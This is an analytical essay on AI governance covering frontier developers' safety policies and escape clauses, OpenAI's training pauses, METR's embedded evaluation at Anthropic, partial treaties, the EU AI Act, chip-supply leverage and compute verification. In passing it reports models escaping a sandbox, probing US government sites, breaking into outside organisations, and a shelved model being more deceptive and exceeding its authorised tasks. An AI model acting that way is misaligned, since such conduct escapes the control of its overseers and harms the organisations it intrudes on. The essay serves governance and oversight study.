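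In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, asked a panel of experts to grade seven developers on 33 indicators. Anthropic had the best overall grade, a C+, and no company got more than a D for its plans to keep superhuman systems under control. The panel graded companies against what it thought they should do, so the grades are better evidence of how much the companies have promised than of whether they keep those promises.

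### Promises with a way out

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, requires safeguards before the company releases a model with certain dangerous capabilities. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust those requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google's policy has a milder version of the idea. It describes some of its protections as recommendations for the whole industry, on the grounds that they would do society little good if only one company adopted them.

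Anthropic has moved furthest from its original commitments. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed it to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safety measures. A later version let it lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, since Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. In May 2025, shortly before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered threats from sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge to pause. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It commits Anthropic to delaying development only if Anthropic believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral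 commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

Anthropic also promised regular public reports on the risks of its models and a published plan for reducing them. These promises of openness replaced a promise of restraint. The managerial school would consider them useful, while the enforcement school would say they are easy to make. Anthropic could also plausibly say that it wasn't leading, and so didn't meet the remaining condition for a delay, because Kan and colleagues ranked OpenAI's best model first in November 2026.

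These clauses are to be expected in a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier example of two rivals, a company that promises to hold back unconditionally risks the worst payoff, 0. If it reserves the right to race once its rival does, its worst lasting payoff is 1. Any company that doubts its rivals will want such a clause, even if it would much prefer that everyone held back.

An escape clause can also help to deter cheating, because a rival knows that its payoff of 4 from racing alone will soon shrink to 1. Downs and colleagues say deep agreements need this kind of punishment. But the clause deters cheating only if the other company would notice the breach and respond quickly. A rival that weakens its safeguards in secret keeps its advantage until somebody finds out.

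With more than two developers, such clauses also make every company's promise depend on the least careful company. Suppose that each of the five leading American developers independently has a 90% chance of keeping strong safeguards for a year. The chance that all five do so is 59%, falling to 39% if the four leading Chinese developers are included on the same assumptions. Otherwise, at least one company gives the others grounds to relax. Each can then say, perhaps truthfully, that its own lapse adds little to a danger that already exists.

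A California law has made these policies partly enforceable since January 2026. A large developer that breaks its published framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The company largely decides what the framework contains and may rewrite it if it publishes the new version and its reasons. This gives cautious companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause about eight weeks after the law took effect, though Kaplan attributed the decision to competition, and a $1 million fine is tiny compared with the value of a frontier model.

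### What OpenAI gave up

OpenAI has twice stopped training some of its models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the first pause on 18 August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The second came in September, just after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted unexpectedly on federal websites, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

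OpenAI later gave the dates of the September pause as 20 September to 1 October, or eleven days. Its $50 billion commitment to computing power for 2026 works out at roughly $137 million a day, so the pause would have wasted about $1.5 billion if all of that capacity had stood idle. The real cost was almost certainly much lower, because the pause covered only the most capable models, and chips that are not training a model can serve customers. OpenAI was short of chips for serving customers. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that month that the company had stopped selling new $200 ChatGPT subscriptions to save capacity for existing users. An eleven-day pause would use up less than a tenth of a four-month lead over Chinese developers, though OpenAI's American rivals are closer.

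Outsiders had to take OpenAI's word for when the pause began, what it covered and whether the new safeguards justified ending it. Condon wrote that OpenAI decided to pause hours after the disclosure on Friday 25 September, but OpenAI later said the pause had begun five days earlier. Both could be true if OpenAI stopped some work first and the rest later.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, and Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. A missing release is much easier to confirm than a pause in training. Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026) calls the decision one of the clearest recent examples of a company slowing down because it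 could not trust a model's behaviour. OpenAI lost some weeks of sales and prestige, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. It also had a commercial reason to wait, because few businesses want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions.

The White House accord cannot have caused any of this, because the second pause began before the signing and reports of the shelved model appeared the day before it. OpenAI's own policy may have played a part, since it forbids releasing some models without adequate safeguards. Fear of lawsuits and new laws may have too, because the models had intruded on real companies and government agencies and lawmakers were demanding a slowdown. OpenAI is clearly willing to stop for a while after something has gone wrong, but this is weaker evidence that it would stop before an accident, or for long enough that a rival could overtake it. Basu notes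 a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems.

### Two essays on pacing

In September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued for deliberately limiting how fast the best models improve. Under his three-step plan, companies would first give outside evaluators lasting access to their work. Democratic governments and the industry would then jointly govern the speed of development, and the United States would seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls. Amodei thought that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage and might make AI much safer. If he is right, companies would gain little by cheating on a modest speed limit, so a modest penalty could deter them.

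ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk and others also said development needed to slow down. Altman called the proposal for evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. He told staff that rival laboratories might coordinate a voluntary pause, though Siddiqui adds that competitors could find it hard to agree. Companies that agree to slow down could also break antitrust law. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before working on safety, but without one, a company can improve its own safety much more easily than it can agree on a pause with its rivals.

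The race continued even on the day the executives signed the accord, when OpenAI presented a new range of products for more independent AI agents. According to Basu, OpenAI was also seeking at least $30 billion from investors. Altman did say it would delay its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay has some cost, but OpenAI can list later and raise private money in the meantime. The president did not want a slowdown either, telling reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" while it led China.

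*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turns the plan into five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to testing and auditing, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also pace the frontier generally and set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human help. Amodei writes that Anthropic has taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily and hopes to formalise them over time. He still considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

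Amodei relies on what he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks people who accept its job offers to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice persuaded them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Reputation would work here much as Simmons thinks it works with the IMF's rules, with recruits and customers in place of investors. Reputation can reward only the practices they can see. Amodei also says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission, but outsiders can check this only in part.

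The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also draws its rivals into a race to build superintelligence. He argues that this is a bad trade if the best safety practices are still inadequate, and that Anthropic could set an example from second place. Amodei concedes that a company in second place has some influence on safety, but he thinks the leader has more. This gives a safety-minded company a reason to stay ahead, but to its competitors, staying ahead for that reason looks the same as racing.

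### Evaluators with badges

The most concrete part of the essays is Anthropic's promise to give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. METR had begun such work before Amodei announced the commitment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team was at the company between 12 August and 29 October and did the work of about two and a half full-time employees. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

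METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and said it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of a composite capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

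Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason, since a report that helped rivals move faster would defeat the purpose of pacing. But because of the redactions, readers can't check the main finding and have to trust METR, which was at least free to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and suggests that Congress subpoena the rest.

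In August Anthropic had published a risk report saying that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. The access revealed that the private version was less certain, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. There, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered that figure more likely too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

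The difference mattered because Anthropic's policy contains a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR had already criticised Anthropic publicly in May, when it found that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey (METR, 2026). Although METR works at the company's invitation, its willingness to publish such findings makes it more useful than an evaluator that always agrees.

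This arrangement still depends on the company's cooperation. After its first review in 2025, METR warned that its methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game them. Interviews and internal data help an inspector only if the company does not prepare the answers or keep its important project outside the review. The evaluators also cannot stop a training run.

The scrutiny took up Anthropic's staff time, risked leaks and caused some embarrassment, though perhaps less than it seems. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the news that its models were improving twice as fast might please investors even though it would alarm a regulator. In a securities filing on 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said it had met the acceleration threshold, because of what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.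 Until February, Anthropic had pledged to pause or stop training if it could not show adequate safeguards at such a point. The policy that replaced the pledge allows it to report the danger and continue training.

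## Can an agreement without the leading countries matter?

Members of an AI treaty without the United States or China would probably comply with it, since few of them would have anything to give up. The treaty could still matter if its members had leverage over developers in the countries that stayed out. Governments have banned several kinds of weapon without the strongest military powers, and the bans on nuclear weapons and landmines show how much effect such a treaty can have.

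### The nuclear ban

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons forbids its members to make, own, use or host nuclear weapons. A UN conference adopted it in 2017 by 122 votes to one, and it came into force in 2021. More than seventy states have joined, but none of the nine states with nuclear weapons has. Almost all the members had already renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the new treaty required little more of them. South Africa, the only member that had built its own nuclear weapons, dismantled them decades before it joined.

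The members' first review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026. There, the UN secretary-general urged the remaining states to ratify, allAfrica (2026) reports. According to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026), the members agreed to help communities harmed by nuclear testing but put off setting up an international trust fund.

The treaty banning nuclear weapons has had no obvious effect on the nuclear powers' arsenals. Some pension funds have sold their shares in companies that make the weapons, but those companies depend on government orders. The United States still opposed the ban. In 2016 it warned its NATO allies that a ban could disrupt their joint nuclear planning, and in 2020 it urged governments that had ratified the treaty to withdraw. One practical reason is that it keeps nuclear bombs in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the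 Netherlands and Turkey. If any of these countries joined, the United States would have to remove its bombs from that country. None has joined, but such a treaty can constrain a power outside it if a member controls something that power needs.

### The landmine ban

There is better evidence that the landmine ban influenced countries that didn't join. In the 1990s, talks on mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the same forum that now discusses autonomous weapons, produced only modest limits because every state had a veto. Canada invited willing governments to write a treaty outside that forum. In December 1997, 122 of them signed a complete ban on using, making, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), which draws on the campaigners' annual Landmine Monitor, reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their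 stocks, more than 55 million mines in all. The treaty required some members to make major changes. Finland, for example, joined in 2012 and destroyed about a million mines that its army had counted on to defend a long land border.

The United States, China and Russia never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but for two decades the United States behaved much as a member would. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) notes that it made no new mines, transferred none until it supplied Ukraine in 2024, and paid more than any other country for mine clearance. Just Security reports that American forces used a single mine munition, in Afghanistan in 2002, between the 1991 Gulf War and the announcement of a new policy more than twenty years later. The Joint Chiefs of Staff still called landmines "a valuable tool", so the United States did not hold back simply because it had no use for them.

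The treaty may have caused some of this restraint by making mines shameful, but it can't have caused all of it. Congress stopped American mine exports in 1992, five years before the treaty existed, and American forces had little need for minefields in the wars they fought afterwards. Russia and Myanmar faced the same stigma, yet Landmine Monitor (2025) found both using mines extensively. American policy also changed with the president. FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group, reports that the US loosened its rules in 2020, tightened them in 2022 and loosened them again in December 2025. Abramson reports that the latest policy lets commanders decide for themselves where to use self-disabling mines, which the treaty also bans.

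Members that wanted mines again behaved much as Japan did with battleships. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice in the summer of 2025, citing the threat from Russia, and each left six months later. Poland was the last, on 20 February 2026. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start making mines. The treaty does not let a country leave while it is at war, so Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. The other members replied that this was impossible and called on Ukraine to keep working within the treaty. They imposed no penalty, and ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that researchers found Ukraine had used mines.

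The mine ban treaty still has 162 members, and the departures reduced its membership by about 3%. But the five countries that left, along with Ukraine, were among the members with the most reason to want mines, and they changed their minds because a powerful neighbour had never accepted the ban. An AI agreement among middle powers could lose members in the same way if they came to think that a rival's unrestrained models threatened their survival.

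### Europe's market

Stigma works slowly, and countries outside the agreement can decide how much they care about it. The government of a large market has more direct influence, because any company that wants to sell there has to obey the local rules, whether or not its own government approves. The European Union has used this influence on frontier AI through its AI Act.

The Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many different tasks, to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" have heavier duties. They must test these models, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.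 The harms include biological and chemical weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used more than six times that amount and Grok 4 about fifty times.

A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply with the Act. A company that signs its safety chapter promises to go ahead with developing or releasing a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. This resembles the Seoul commitment, except that a regulator can question the company's judgement. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral signed the whole code when it opened. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it. None of the leading Chinese developers was among the first signatories. Chatham House calls the code non-binding and highly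 contested. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), it can demand documents, examine models, order a provider to correct a problem, have a model withdrawn from the European market, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Mätzler (2026), a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission sent its first formal questions on 24 August, with extra ones for the makers of the riskiest models.

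The hacking incidents of that summer have given the Commission its first difficult case. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews story that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about how their models broke into outside organisations, but that the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, found them insufficient and sent formal requests. By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the investigations could open that month or slip to January. The Commission would say only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

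The main legal question is whether the Act covers what happened, since it exempts research and both incidents occurred during testing. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the companies may have failed to assess risks properly during internal research, but lawyers doubt that the Act covers such work. If the lawyers are right, a developer could train a dangerous model and use it inside the company, and European rules would apply only when the company prepared to sell it. That would leave out the most important models if companies use their best systems for AI research before anyone else can use them.

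### What a developer would pay to stay

A market can't make a company give up more than the company earns there, because it can always leave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer sells €40 billion of services a year worldwide and earns €2 billion in profit on its European sales. The largest possible fine for one breach would be €1.2 billion. If following a European rule cost the company €500 million a year, it would comply. If the rule cost €3 billion a year, it would do better to leave. And if skipping a safeguard were worth €10 billion because it let the company build a much better model first, neither the fine nor the loss of the European market would stop it.

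A developer that leaves also loses its European customers to competitors that stay, and they can spend the revenue on catching up. So the pressure to stay is greatest when all the developers face the same rule and none can be sure that the others will leave too.

The effect outside Europe also depends on whether a company can treat European users differently. A company can label AI-generated pictures only in Europe, but it can't protect a model's weights from theft only for Europeans, and it usually tests a model once for everyone. A European rule on testing or security could therefore change how American developers test or protect their models worldwide, which scholars call the Brussels Effect. Chatham House finds that this effect has yet to appear in AI, at least among governments, since many that might have copied the Act have chosen other approaches.

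Companies have responded to European regulators both by complying and by withholding products, as this reasoning suggests. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then returned four weeks later with clearer privacy notices and an age check. These changes were minor, and access to the Italian market was worth making them. In 2024 Meta withheld new image-capable Llama models from European users and blamed unpredictable regulation. *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer 2025) says that numerous companies have likewise withheld models from Europe. So far, no leading developer is publicly known to have cancelled or redesigned a training run because of the AI Act. Signing the code is weaker evidence that regulation changes what companies do, because the frontier developers that signed already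 had similar safety policies, just as some governments had already met the IMF's rules before accepting them.

Washington can also retaliate on behalf of its companies. In August 2025 Donald Trump threatened countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory with new tariffs and limits on American chip exports. Europe buys most of its advanced AI chips and models from American companies, so it would suffer badly in such a dispute. Chatham House thinks that fear of an American backlash, together with pressure from industry, has already moved the EU away from safety and towards competitiveness. By its account, the digital industry's annual lobbying spending in Brussels rose by more than half in four years, to $175 million. France and Germany also lobbied successfully to weaken the Act's rules on general-purpose models before it passed.

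The EU has so far retreated only partly. A later law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as the European Commission notes. But the EU began enforcing the duties on the largest models on schedule, a year after Trump's threat.

### Chips

A developer can survive without European customers but not without advanced chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many steps in making them depend on one to three companies in the whole world. The sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Several of the narrowest steps are outside both the United States and China:

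| Step | Main holder | When leading developers would feel a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest circuits | Netherlands (ASML, the only maker) | After years, or sooner if ASML also stopped servicing old machines |
| Mirrors for those machines | Germany (Zeiss, the only maker) | After years |
| Light-sensitive coatings for the wafers | Japan (several firms) | Within months |
| Making the leading AI chips | Taiwan (TSMC) | Within months |
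| Fast memory for AI chips | South Korea (SK Hynix and Samsung) | Within months |

Belfield proposes using this concentration to enforce safety rules. Governments would let a company gather the chips for a frontier training run only if it submitted to oversight, and a "Secure Chips Agreement" would let countries import advanced chips only if they had a certified regulatory system. He expects the United States to lead this effort. If it refused, Taiwan or the Netherlands could in principle impose the same conditions alone.

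Taiwan could put great pressure on an AI developer by cutting off its supply of new chips. Suppose the developer's computing power would otherwise double every year. It would keep the chips it had, but after one year it would have half the computing power it had planned, and after two years a quarter. It could still train models at the present scale, so a cut-off would prevent much larger training runs but leave today's dangers in place. A cut-off would also be hard to confine to AI, since the same factories supply chips for hospitals, phones and weather forecasting.

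China, one of the leading countries, already faces such a cut-off. Since 2019 the Dutch government has refused to let ASML sell its most advanced chipmaking machines to China, and in 2023 Japan and the Netherlands restricted more equipment. Chinese chipmakers remain far behind, which is a large part of why Huawei produces much less AI computing power than Nvidia. The chipmaking countries can therefore hold back a leading power, but they acted at the urging of the United States and with its protection.

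The countries in the chip supply chain would take a much greater risk if they cut off American developers in the same way. American companies supply the software for designing chips and many of the machines in TSMC's and Samsung's factories, and ASML builds the light source for its best machines in San Diego. In 2020 the United States used this dependence to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei. TSMC earns most of its revenue from American customers, and Taiwan, Japan and South Korea all rely on the United States for their defence. To take that risk, the Taiwanese government would have to believe that an American AI model threatened it more than losing American weapons would, which is hard to imagine short of a catastrophe.

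Chip-making countries may also lose leverage by using it. When Japan tightened controls on exports of three chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korean firms found other sources and kept their factories running. TSMC now makes advanced chips in Arizona as well as in Taiwan. A threat to cut off supplies would speed up such moves, so a chip-making country might be able to use its position only once.

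Supply pressure can change American policy, though. After China announced broad controls on rare-earth metals in October 2025, the United States suspended a new export rule aimed at the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China suspended its controls in return. China could use this pressure because it was strong enough to bear the American response. The chip-making allies are in a different position, and since December 2025 Japan and South Korea have belonged to Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing the chip supply chain.

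### Data centres

Countries that host data centres have less power, because less than a fifth of the world's AI hardware is outside the United States and China. The Gulf states, Malaysia, Japan, India and several European countries have large sites or are building them, and a host can require a licence for big training runs or switch off the electricity. An American developer forced to move its work home would lose some time and money, but a Chinese developer that rents chips in Malaysia would lose more, because American export controls keep it from buying the same chips in China.

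However, hosts compete for business. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because of the strain on its power supply, and much of the growth moved across the strait to Johor in Malaysia. A strict host would probably lose AI business the same way, unless its neighbours were equally strict. The United States could also refuse to license chip exports to any host that used its data centres against American companies, and the Gulf states especially need those chips.

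### Promising before it costs anything

A country without frontier capacity gives up nothing today by promising never to train very large models without inspection. The promise would start to constrain the country if it later acquired the means. One advantage of signing early is that no domestic company exists yet to lobby against it.

Such promises would not directly pressure today's leading developers, but they would limit where those developers could go to escape rules at home. They would also weaken the argument that if the leaders held back, newcomers would only overtake them. The leading powers would be unlikely to retaliate, because they would welcome having fewer rivals. For the same reason, they would not need to offer anything in exchange.

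How much an agreement could prevent depends on the size of training run it covers. Belfield assumes that ever-larger runs will continue to drive progress. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and he thought a run 10,000 times larger was possible by 2030, using tens of millions of H100-equivalents and about 5 gigawatts of power. That is probably more chips than Stanford HAI counted worldwide. If the largest runs grow that much, hardly any new countries will reach the frontier, and the agreement will have little to prevent. An agreement that set its limit at a fixed level of danger would affect many more countries, because the computing power needed to reach a given capability keeps falling.

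The record of early promises is mixed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, backed by considerable American pressure, probably helped keep some capable countries from building the bomb. Latin American governments banned nuclear weapons from their region in 1967, but Argentina and Brazil, the two countries most able to build one, fully accepted the ban only in 1994, after giving up their suspect programmes. The landmine withdrawals are more worrying, because five governments that had kept their promise for years could cancel it with only six months' notice. Belfield says the most capable models take months to train, so under similar terms a government could leave an AI treaty and have a forbidden model about a year after giving notice.

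### Could a partial agreement do harm?

McBride and Thierer think that agreements limiting AI would fail and also do harm. They argue that countries cheat when their security or prosperity is at stake, so a safety treaty "will never bind illiberal nations", and countries that obey it will fall behind those that don't. They also expect authoritarian governments to use the bodies these agreements create to weaken international norms, as they say Russia and China have done with rules for the internet. They conclude that the United States should talk to other countries about safety but refuse any binding limit. Their warning is about American restraint, but it applies more strongly to a group of middle powers, which would already be behind.

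They also doubt that governments could agree on what to require. Nuclear controls had a clear aim and covered materials that were scarce and hard to move. With AI, even people within one country disagree about what makes a model safe or well-aligned. Inspectors would also need deep access to models, data and code, which companies and governments are unlikely to grant. Under a treaty without the leading countries, inspectors would have the least access, because the models would belong to outsiders.

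Chatham House adds that making rules without AI capacity causes resentment. Critics accuse Europe of over-regulating an industry in which it has little at stake, since it has few frontier developers and makes few chips. Many poorer countries care more about getting access to AI than about restricting it, and they depend on American or Chinese technology for that access. They would be reluctant to join a group that might put it at risk. Chatham House thinks investment attracts governments more than comprehensive rules do.

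The landmine withdrawals support part of this case, because restraint became harder for the countries closest to an unrestrained power. But the claim that agreements can never bind unwilling nations goes too far. Dutch limits on chip-making machines have constrained China for seven years without its agreement. A Chinese company that offers a model in Europe also falls under the AI Act whether or not Beijing consents, though enforcement is harder if anyone can download the weights. McBride and Thierer also called many fears about AI overblown, but they were writing in January 2025. A year and a half later, models under test at two leading companies were breaking into other organisations' computers.

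Retaliation is the more serious difficulty. Several steps in the chip supply chain are indispensable, so a country that controls one could cut off the leading developers on its own, but it would then face American retaliation alone. If Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan acted together, punishing them all would hurt the United States much more. Washington could still offer one of them a private deal on tariffs or defence, and each would have reason to accept before the others did.

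## Could a leading developer's cheating be detected and punished?

Oil tanker crews used to deliberately dump a million tonnes or more of oil into the sea every year. After a delivery, the crew filled some cargo tanks with seawater as ballast and washed out the others, and the captain pumped the oily mixture overboard before reaching port. Governments tried to stop this by limiting how much oil captains could discharge and by requiring owners to fit cleaner equipment. Captains widely broke the discharge limits, but owners almost always obeyed the equipment rule.

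### Tanks that an inspector can see

In *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, Mitchell (1995) describes how hard the discharge limits were to enforce. More than 50 miles from land, for example, a captain could release no more than 60 litres of oil per mile. A patrol aircraft or ship had to catch a captain exceeding this limit, and only the country where the tanker was registered could prosecute. Downs and colleagues report that under earlier limits, between 1954 and 1978, tankers discharged three to thirty times the legal amount.

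In 1978 governments agreed that large tankers must carry equipment such as separate tanks for ballast water, which kept the water from touching the oil. Separate tanks cost about $5 million per ship, left less room for cargo and added $1,500 to the cost of each voyage. Yet almost all owners complied. An inspector in any port could see whether a ship had the equipment, and the port could turn the ship away or detain it. A day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, so a port would have had to hold a ship for 250 days to match the price of the tanks. But a ship without the equipment would face the same treatment at every port until its owner complied.

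Both rules applied to the same countries in the same years, and both gave the industry strong economic reasons to cheat. Mitchell's *Regime Design Matters* therefore credits the difference to the design of the rules. The equipment rule made breaches visible, carried a credible penalty, relied on inspection systems that already existed, and prevented dumping instead of punishing it afterwards. The evidence on fifty environmental agreements didn't compare demanding rules that had strong penalties with demanding rules that lacked them, and this case comes close to doing so. It can't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of visibility, because the equipment rule had both.

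A cap on training compute resembles the discharge limit, because the forbidden act takes place inside a building, lasts a few months and leaves behind only a file. A duty to keep all large groups of AI chips in registered data centres, with monitoring devices attached, is more like the equipment rule. An inspector could check compliance on any day, and an owner who refused entry would already be in breach.

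The comparison is weakest on punishment. A tanker has to call at foreign ports, but a data centre in Tennessee or Inner Mongolia stays in one country, and the government that could most easily shut it down may be the one cheating.

### What inspectors could check

Inspectors would have two jobs. They would have to confirm that known data centres are doing the work their owners declare, and that nobody is running undeclared ones. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six largely independent layers of checks for projects that use thousands of chips for months:

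| Layer | What it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | A log of what each chip did | Some versions are common, but a determined state could probably defeat them |
| Taps on the connections between chips | Data that doesn't match the declared work | Needs research; owners could fit some versions to existing chips |
| Sensors for power use and similar signals | More activity than the owner declared | Needs research; owners could fit them to existing chips |
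| Whistleblower programmes | False declarations and secret projects | Could start now |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | Could start now |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, purchases and plans | Already in use |

The device-based layers rely partly on compute accounting, which resembles a financial audit. A data centre keeps a register of its jobs. Inspectors rerun parts of some jobs on a computer that both sides trust and check that the results match. They then add up the computing time used by the verified jobs to see whether enough is left over for a forbidden run.

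A site with 100,000 H100 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, would need all of them for 29 days to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. That is about 69 million chip-hours, out of the 876 million the site has in a year. If inspectors can account for 95% of the year's chip-hours, the remaining 44 million are too few to complete the run. Outsiders could have used the same method to confirm when OpenAI's training pause in September began and ended.

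The layers support each other because they fail in different ways. A power meter can't reveal a building that inspectors don't know exists, but an electrician who worked there might. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the six layers has a 30% chance of catching a given breach. If they are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one catches it, and a 66% chance that at least one of the three layers that depend on people does. Independence is an optimistic assumption, though, because a government that keeps its project to a small, loyal team weakens whistleblowing, interviews and foreign spying all at once.

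More layers also produce more false alarms. If each layer wrongly flagged 1% of sites in a year, inspectors watching 335 sites would get about 20 false alarms a year. If governments acted only when two layers agreed, false alarms would fall to about one every two years, but the chance of catching a real breach would fall from 88% to 58%. Deterring a developer that stood to gain $10 billion by cheating would then require a penalty of more than $17 billion, instead of a little over $11 billion. Punishing obstruction could avoid some of this trade-off. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, as nuclear inspectors can presume the worst of a state that shuts them out.

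Some checks could begin immediately. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras without any new technology. They thought that in under two years engineers could design and test a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks its work, and then add it to existing chips. Most of the other methods needed years of research.

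Nearly two years later, the technical methods were still unfinished. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world instead of inspecting every chip. The record would provide raw evidence for other checks, but it would not reveal hidden data centres.

Governments that didn't trust the devices could switch the chips off instead. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests letting a rival's inspectors confirm that the machines have no power. This check would be reliable, but the owners would lose everything they earn from running existing models. Better devices would therefore make an agreement much cheaper for its members, even where a crude check is already possible.

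Inspectors can also watch people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with a ban on certain AI research. Scher estimates that only tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Inspectors could interview them, work full-time inside laboratories as METR's evaluators briefly did at Anthropic, and require several employees from different divisions to sign statements that no forbidden work is under way. Scher suggests paying whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The Commission gives them 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

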